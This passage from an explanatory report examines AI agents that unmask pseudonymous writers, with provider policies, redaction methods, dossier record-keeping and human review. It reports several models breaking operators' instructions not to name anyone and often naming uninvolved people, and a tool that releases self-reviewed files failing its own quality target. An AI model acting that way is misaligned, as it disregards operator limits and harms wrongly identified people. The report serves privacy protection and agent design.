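Companies that supply models also restrict how customers use them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, whose current version took effect on 12 November 2026, bans unmasking people from pseudonymous activity, or compiling dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, and they draw partly on surveillance misuse the company had observed over the past year. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, focus on private information, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* focuses on tracking.

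| Company | Rule on identifying or profiling people | Rule on decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No unmasking or dossiers for the purpose of harassment, intimidation, surveillance or harm | A qualified person must review recommendations in areas such as employment, and the person affected must know that AI was involved |
| OpenAI | No aggregating, profiling or distributing of private or sensitive information without the person's authorization | No automated high-stakes actions in areas such as employment without human review |
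| Google | No tracking or monitoring of people without their consent | No unsupervised automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas |

Anthropic's rule allows or forbids the manager's search depending on why he wants the name. He could type the same request whether he meant to punish the author or ask about the cracks. OpenAI's rule depends largely on what counts as private. A public staff page lists Velmarsh's employer, but a claim that she secretly runs an account is much easier to call private. Neither company sets a standard of evidence for linking an account to a person.

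Anthropic's review rule would help Velmarsh most if her employer disciplined her on an agent's recommendation. The employer would have to tell her that AI was involved, so she would at least learn there was something to challenge. But the rule exempts internal research and analysis that isn't the final recommendation. If the agent only supplied the name and a manager decided what to do, the employer could argue that the exemption applied.

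Journalists may use Anthropic's models to analyse or track people unless the purpose is forbidden. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the company also no longer lists journalism as a high-risk use. An editor who uses an agent to unmask an account must therefore rely on the newsroom's own checks.

Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of five LLM providers in November 2025 and found large differences in how strict and specific they were. Models also refuse some, but not all, requests to identify people. Anyone can run an open-weight model without its developer's monitoring, and two of the five most accurate configurations in the tests by Wen and Li used such models.

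### Removing clues from the text

A writer, or an organisation that publishes interviews, can remove identifying clues before an agent reads the text. Wen and Li tested several ways to do this on 143 of their invented interviews with real people, using 12 model configurations.

| Change to the interviews | Average share identified correctly | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
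| Masking names, places and similar terms | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| The same masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 1.50% |
| Redacting passages that a trained model marks as identifying | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replacing true details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

Masking names did little because most of the remaining clues were ordinary phrases, such as a job description combined with a project and a time period. At least one configuration still identified the person in 85.3% of the masked interviews. The researchers trained a small model to find the passages worth redacting, using examples derived from the agents' searches and reasoning. False details worked about as well on average and kept every configuration from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews.

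For someone like Velmarsh, redaction is much safer than false details. If the deckhand deleted his explanation of the late bearing, the agent would have less reason to look for an engineer. If he pretended to design bridges, he would protect himself by making Velmarsh look more suspicious. The accuracy figures don't measure how often this happens, because they count only correct identifications. But a failed identification can still harm someone. When agents in Wen and Li's main tests retrieved the right person but didn't choose them, they named somebody else 81.6% of the time.

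In a May 2026 paper, Li and colleagues presented AURA, a more careful way to rewrite text. A model with web search first lists details that could identify the speaker. AURA then rewrites the text until a model can no longer infer those details or a set number of attempts runs out. It compares the rewrite with the original, generates several replacements for only the passages that changed, and chooses the version that reveals least. If two versions reveal equally little, it keeps the one that preserves more useful content.

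They tested AURA on the 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection that they had judged identifiable. After the fullest version of AURA rewrote the text, agents identified 0 to 7 of the 53, depending on the models used. After ordinary masking of names, agents identified 26 to 40. An earlier rewriting method that also used a language model left 10 to 12 identifiable.

AURA kept only 72% to 76% of the content that a researcher might want, measured as combinations of facts about a speaker and what the speaker reported, while ordinary masking kept about 96%. A method with a mathematical privacy guarantee reduced identifications to zero at its strictest setting but preserved none of those combinations.

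AURA offers no such guarantee, and a stronger agent might find clues that these agents missed. Zero identifications in 53 interviews is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 6%. The speakers never confirmed the reference identities, and the counts again leave out wrong names. AURA is a good option for an organisation preparing interviews for publication. It would help ebbtable less, because the deckhand would have to rewrite years of posts, and other people may already have copied them.

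Some defences try to stop a model from inferring traits. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, combined targeted rewriting with added text that leads a model to decline. On open models, this cut the accuracy of trait inference from about 50% to below 5%. The added text requires access to the model's internal probabilities, so they could use only the rewriting on closed models. For models that still answer, they offer a variant that steers the guess towards a false trait. This variant has the same drawback as false details.

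### Telling an agent not to name anyone

Some agents never need to identify anyone, such as those that summarise interviews or analyse sales. Their operators can give them a standing instruction not to identify people. In Wen and Li's tests, this lowered the average rate of correct identification from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any change to the text did. GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from over 95% to zero. But Gemini 3.7 Flash still named the right person in 50.3% of interviews, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 42.7% to 47.6%.

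The responses that broke the instruction were also often wrong. The 12 configurations produced 1,716 responses, and 727 of them named a specific person. Based on the accuracy figures, about 370 of those included the right name. The other 357 or so, nearly half, named only people who had nothing to do with the interview.

The 989 responses that withheld a name weren't always safe either. In 37% of them, the agent had retrieved the right name, so anyone with access to the search log could find it. And 58% still described the person in detail. One gave a field of research, two institutions and an unusual job title. A reader could easily search for these details and might then choose a wrong person whom the agent had never named. An operator who relies on this instruction therefore has to limit what the agent can search for and who can read its logs, as well as check its answers.

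### Stopping, comparing and counting during the search

An agent asked to name someone needs rules for when to stop. *mimeo* (Kassis, 2026) describes a tool of the same name that compiles a named expert's public work into a file for other agents. Before collecting anything, the tool uses one web search and one model call to check whether several notable people share the name. If so, it asks the user to choose. If no user is present, it stops and reports what extra detail it needs. The check adds little to a full run, which takes about 38 model calls.

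The check looks for notable people, so another Nora Velmarsh with no public profile probably wouldn't trigger it. The tool also saves the user's choice for later runs, so a wrong choice can persist. An agent compiling a dossier would need to repeat the check for each new page, because the first page may be about the engineer and the fifth about someone else.

Some research on agents recommends that they ask the user when several candidates remain. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) suggests including a distinguishing detail in the question, such as whether the user means the Alex on the launch team or the Alex in customer success. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests agents under a similar rule, which tells them to ask instead of guessing when a search finds several candidates.

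Asking the user to choose works when the user knows the answer. Someone who wants to send a message knows which Alex they mean. The port manager doesn't know who runs ebbtable, so if the agent asked him to choose between Velmarsh and her colleague, he could only guess. The agent should instead report that both women fit, that the author may be someone else, and that it can't name anyone.

Tests of whether an assistant asks clarifying questions can also miss cases where people share a name. The benchmark in *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) leaves out a question about the profession of a man with an ordinary name, because a normal assistant would have no strong reason to ask which man the user meant. That is sensible for everyday chat, but in a dossier, ambiguities that nobody notices are the most likely to do harm.

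If the search continues, the agent should keep the rival candidates and the reasons for doubting each. Shi and colleagues argue that this information is needed at the next step to decide whether to trust a result, check it or try again. The list should also include "someone not yet found", or the agent may treat the best remaining candidate as the answer. Keeping rivals slows the search and lengthens the file. It also means storing more information about people who will mostly turn out to be uninvolved, so the operator should delete their details once the case is closed.

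The agent also has to look for evidence that would rule out the candidate it favours. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) describes an agent that found two surnames for the same woman and had to determine which was her birth name. It trusted the source it preferred and planned another search using the surname given there. A second component changed the plan, so the agent read both articles in full and worked out when she had used each name. The name it had preferred was correct, and the agent now had evidence for it.

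For Velmarsh, such a search would cover her birth year and whereabouts, as an investigator's would. The agent should also run some searches without her name, such as one for people who worked on the repair. In Xiao and Yu's experiments, simply asking models to seek contrary evidence helped some but made one less accurate. It is therefore safer for the developer to require these searches and show their results in the file, including searches that found nothing.

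Finally, the agent has to count a source and its copies as one. Kassis's tool ranks ideas by how many records support them and removes exact duplicates by web address, but it doesn't catch republished articles, mirror sites or two recordings of the same talk. A stricter rule would group pages by where their information came from and count each group once, treating pages of unknown origin as copies. This would sometimes undervalue independent reports, but that is less likely to lead to a wrong identification than counting copies as separate evidence. The rule also gives some protection against deliberate deception. Anthropic now explicitly bans using its models to build networks of sites that pose as independent sources for the same claim, which suggests that an agent can't assume separate websites are written by different people.

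### A file that can withdraw a link

A dossier should record each claim's source, whether the source states the claim or the agent inferred it, and which link the claim depends on. *Entity Binding Failures* describes a similar record of why an agent chose a particular person or document. The table shows what a dossier on ebbtable would record. Link A is the claim that Velmarsh runs the account, and link B is the claim that the woman on the sailing club's page is the same Nora Velmarsh who works for the engineering firm.

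| No. | Claim | Source | Stated or inferred | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The author lives in or near Saltmere | ebbtable's posts | Inferred | – |
| 2 | The author is an engineer | ebbtable's posts | Inferred | – |
| 3 | Velmarsh is an engineer at the repair firm | Staff page | Stated | – |
| 4 | Velmarsh crews on a friend's boat | Club page | Stated | Link B |
| 5 | The author crews on a friend's boat | Claim 4 | Inferred | Links A and B |
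| 6 | Velmarsh accused the port of hiding cracks | ebbtable's posts | Inferred | Link A |
| 7 | Velmarsh leaked her employer's information | Claims 3 and 6 | Inferred | Link A |

Suppose an investigator withdraws link A because of the conflicting birth year. The program marks every claim that depends on the link, directly or through other claims. Claims 5, 6 and 7 disappear. Claims 3 and 4 are still true of Velmarsh, but the port no longer has a reason to keep them in a file about ebbtable.

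Claim 2 rightly stays in the file because the agent inferred it from the posts before it came across Velmarsh. But the note "occupation confirmed" has to be removed, since it came from her staff page and so depended on link A. The file then shows that "engineer" was always a guess, and the next search can include the repair crew.

If the investigator withdraws only link B, claims 4 and 5 disappear while the accusation in claim 6 remains. The program should then recalculate the probability of link A, because Velmarsh's sailing was part of the evidence for that link. An agent that stored only the final score couldn't do this recalculation.

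Some claims have more than one basis. If a club page also places Velmarsh in Saltmere, claim 1 may have support both from the posts and through link A. A claim should stay as long as at least one basis is intact. Programs called *truth maintenance systems* have followed this rule since the 1970s. Kassis's tool does something similar for whole stages of work. It stores each stage's result with a code calculated from that stage's inputs, and when an input changes, it repeats only the stages that depend on that input.

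Asking a model to keep these records isn't enough. The tool's instructions require a source for every claim, but the program doesn't enforce this, and four of the 22 expert files in its public collection contain a source label that points to nothing. Software can reject any claim that lacks a source or a list of dependencies, but it can't check whether the list is complete. A claim that depends on link A but doesn't list it would therefore remain after the link is withdrawn.

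Software can also check quotations. Kassis's tool compares each quotation with its saved copy of the source and removes any it can't find there. In eight logged runs, it removed 13.2% of 311 quotations. In a smaller test without this check, the files contained two invented sentences among 36 quotations from living people. With the check, none of 34 quotations was invented, though one still had the wrong source.

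Kassis calls a quotation that passes the check *attested*, not *verified*, because a match doesn't prove who said it or that the page is about the right person. In a dossier, labelling Velmarsh's job and her talk as attested facts about her would make it harder to mistake them for evidence that she runs ebbtable.

### When human review becomes a formality

A reviewer can stop a wrong identification, but only by actually examining the file. Anthropic requires reviewers in its high-risk areas to have relevant training or experience and the authority to change the recommendation. These are sensible minimum requirements, but a reviewer who meets them can still approve every identification without checking it.

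The simplest reason is lack of time. In 2023, the US news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. An average dossier from Paleka and colleagues' agent would take about 51 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer who approves one in five minutes can't have read it all, let alone checked it.

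Reviewers also tend to miss rare errors. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Reading a dossier is a different task, but the result suggests that reviewers may become less alert as an agent makes fewer errors.

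A model's review of its own work can be just as superficial. In Kassis's tool, the model that writes a file also scores it out of 10 and revises it up to twice. The target is 8, but only 6 of the 16 files in the logged runs reached it, and the tool released the others anyway. An operator has to decide in advance that a file that fails review won't be released.

The best evidence that human review helps in this kind of work is modest. In the test by d'Entremont and colleagues, the share of correct claims was about twice as high with a final human check, but nearly nine in ten of the reviewed claims were still not confirmed as correct.

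Reviewers should therefore get a short page about the link, separate from the long file about Velmarsh, with the evidence for and against her, the other leading candidates, and the searches that found nothing. They should write down their own estimate before seeing the agent's score, so that the score doesn't influence it. The operator can test reviewers by adding invented cases with links known to be wrong. If a reviewer approves 15 of 20 such cases, the review isn't an effective safeguard.

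The evidence a reviewer requires should depend on how the name will be used. A 42% chance that Velmarsh is the author might justify a few discreet questions at the harbour, but not an email naming her, let alone a decision about her job. The reviewer can apply the earlier rule for penalties and thresholds only if the operator has decided how bad each possible mistake would be. If the manager later wants to use the name for something more serious, the identification needs a new review.

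### Replies and a record of corrections

Velmarsh should have a chance to respond before anyone acts on the identification. To offer more than a denial, she needs to know the evidence as well as the accusation. Anthropic's disclosure rule wouldn't be enough, because it requires only that she learn AI was involved.

Kassis concedes that the people his tool profiles can't review, correct or remove their files, and calls this an unresolved defect in how the system is deployed. Giving people a right of reply takes time. If someone is in danger from the account holder, the risk of warning a real culprit could justify delaying contact, but not skipping the other checks. The reply should go to someone other than the manager who ordered the search, who may already have made up his mind.

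The operator also needs a log of each version of the file, who approved it and who received it. If the port later withdraws the link, it can use the log to send a correction to the colleague who received the email. The correction should state that the link was wrong and ask the colleague to correct anything they passed on.

The log should also include the lasting record that an investigator rejected the link to Velmarsh, and why. That record is itself sensitive, so the port should keep it apart from the material its agents search and let only a program that checks proposed links read it. If an agent proposes Velmarsh again, the program can block the name and send the earlier reasons to a reviewer, who can reopen the question if there is new evidence.
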